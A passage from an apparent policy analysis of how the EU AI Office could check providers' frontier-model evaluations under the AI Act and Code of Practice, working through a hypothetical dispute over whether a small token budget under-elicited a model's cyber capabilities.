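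The disagreement depends largely on why evaluations go wrong. If most faults are honest mistakes, a provider will usually correct them once somebody points them out, and dialogue is enough. If commercial pressure leads companies to stop testing when the result is convenient, their explanations will be biased in the same way, and the AI Office needs evidence from other sources. Both probably happen, and the AI Office cannot tell them apart through dialogue alone.

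The AI Office has some sources of information that do not depend on the provider's management. Employees can securely report possible violations through its whistleblower tool, which may be the only way it learns of a test that the provider left out. Outside evaluators can send it information directly, and the scientific panel can raise an alert. The AI Office can also carry out spot checks. Without any evaluations of its own, it would depend mainly on the providers' evidence, however many documents it demanded. Re-running even two or three evaluations a year, and publishing a summary of the methods, would show providers that it can repeat their work.

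### How a dispute over an open term could be decided

Suppose a provider sets a cyber risk tier at tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. It tests its model with 2.5 million tokens per task and finds that the model reliably completes only two-hour tasks. The AI Office runs the same tasks with 50 million tokens, and the model reliably completes 14-hour tasks. AISI found a similar difference for the strongest models. The AI Office argues that the provider did not "minimise the risk of under-elicitation", as Appendix 3.2 requires. The provider replies that any test can be extended and that it had to stop somewhere.

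A workable reading of "minimise" is that the provider should use the known techniques whose cost is small compared with what depends on the result. A literal reading would oblige the provider to keep adding tokens until nothing more could be gained, which no test could satisfy. If any serious effort were enough, the word would add little. Appendix 3.2 supports the middle reading by requiring elicitation that at least matches the relevant misuse actors. At $10 a run, an attacker could easily afford 50 million tokens, so the provider would have a weak case for using fewer.

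The date of the test would also matter, because the Commission could not fairly blame a provider for ignoring a technique that nobody had published yet. The new result would then be a reason to update the assessment under Measure 7.6. The case for a breach would be much stronger if the provider had given the same model 50 million tokens for a programming benchmark in its launch announcement, because the provider evidently knew that the token budget affected the score.

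The parties would probably try to settle the matter through dialogue. If that failed, the Commission would have to base its decision on the AI Act, because the Code is voluntary. It would have to show that the provider's testing fell short of the state of the art required by Article 55(1)(a), and that the provider had acted intentionally or negligently. The Code would still matter as a detailed description of good testing. When setting a fine, the Commission must take account of commitments made under a code of practice. This might help a signatory that had made a serious effort to keep its commitments, but one that had ignored them would probably get little credit for having made them.

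The Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on a fine and may cancel, reduce or increase it. Its judges could ask what the provider knew, what a larger token budget would have cost, and whether the result would have changed the release decision, without having to determine the ideal budget. Logs from both sets of runs would be better evidence than expert opinions about the meaning of "minimise".

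Few disputes are likely to get that far. Most will probably end in a private dialogue, where only the provider involved learns what the AI Office expects. The AI Office could publish its interpretation without naming the company. For example, it could state that an evaluator must raise the token budget until the score stops rising or explain why it stopped earlier.
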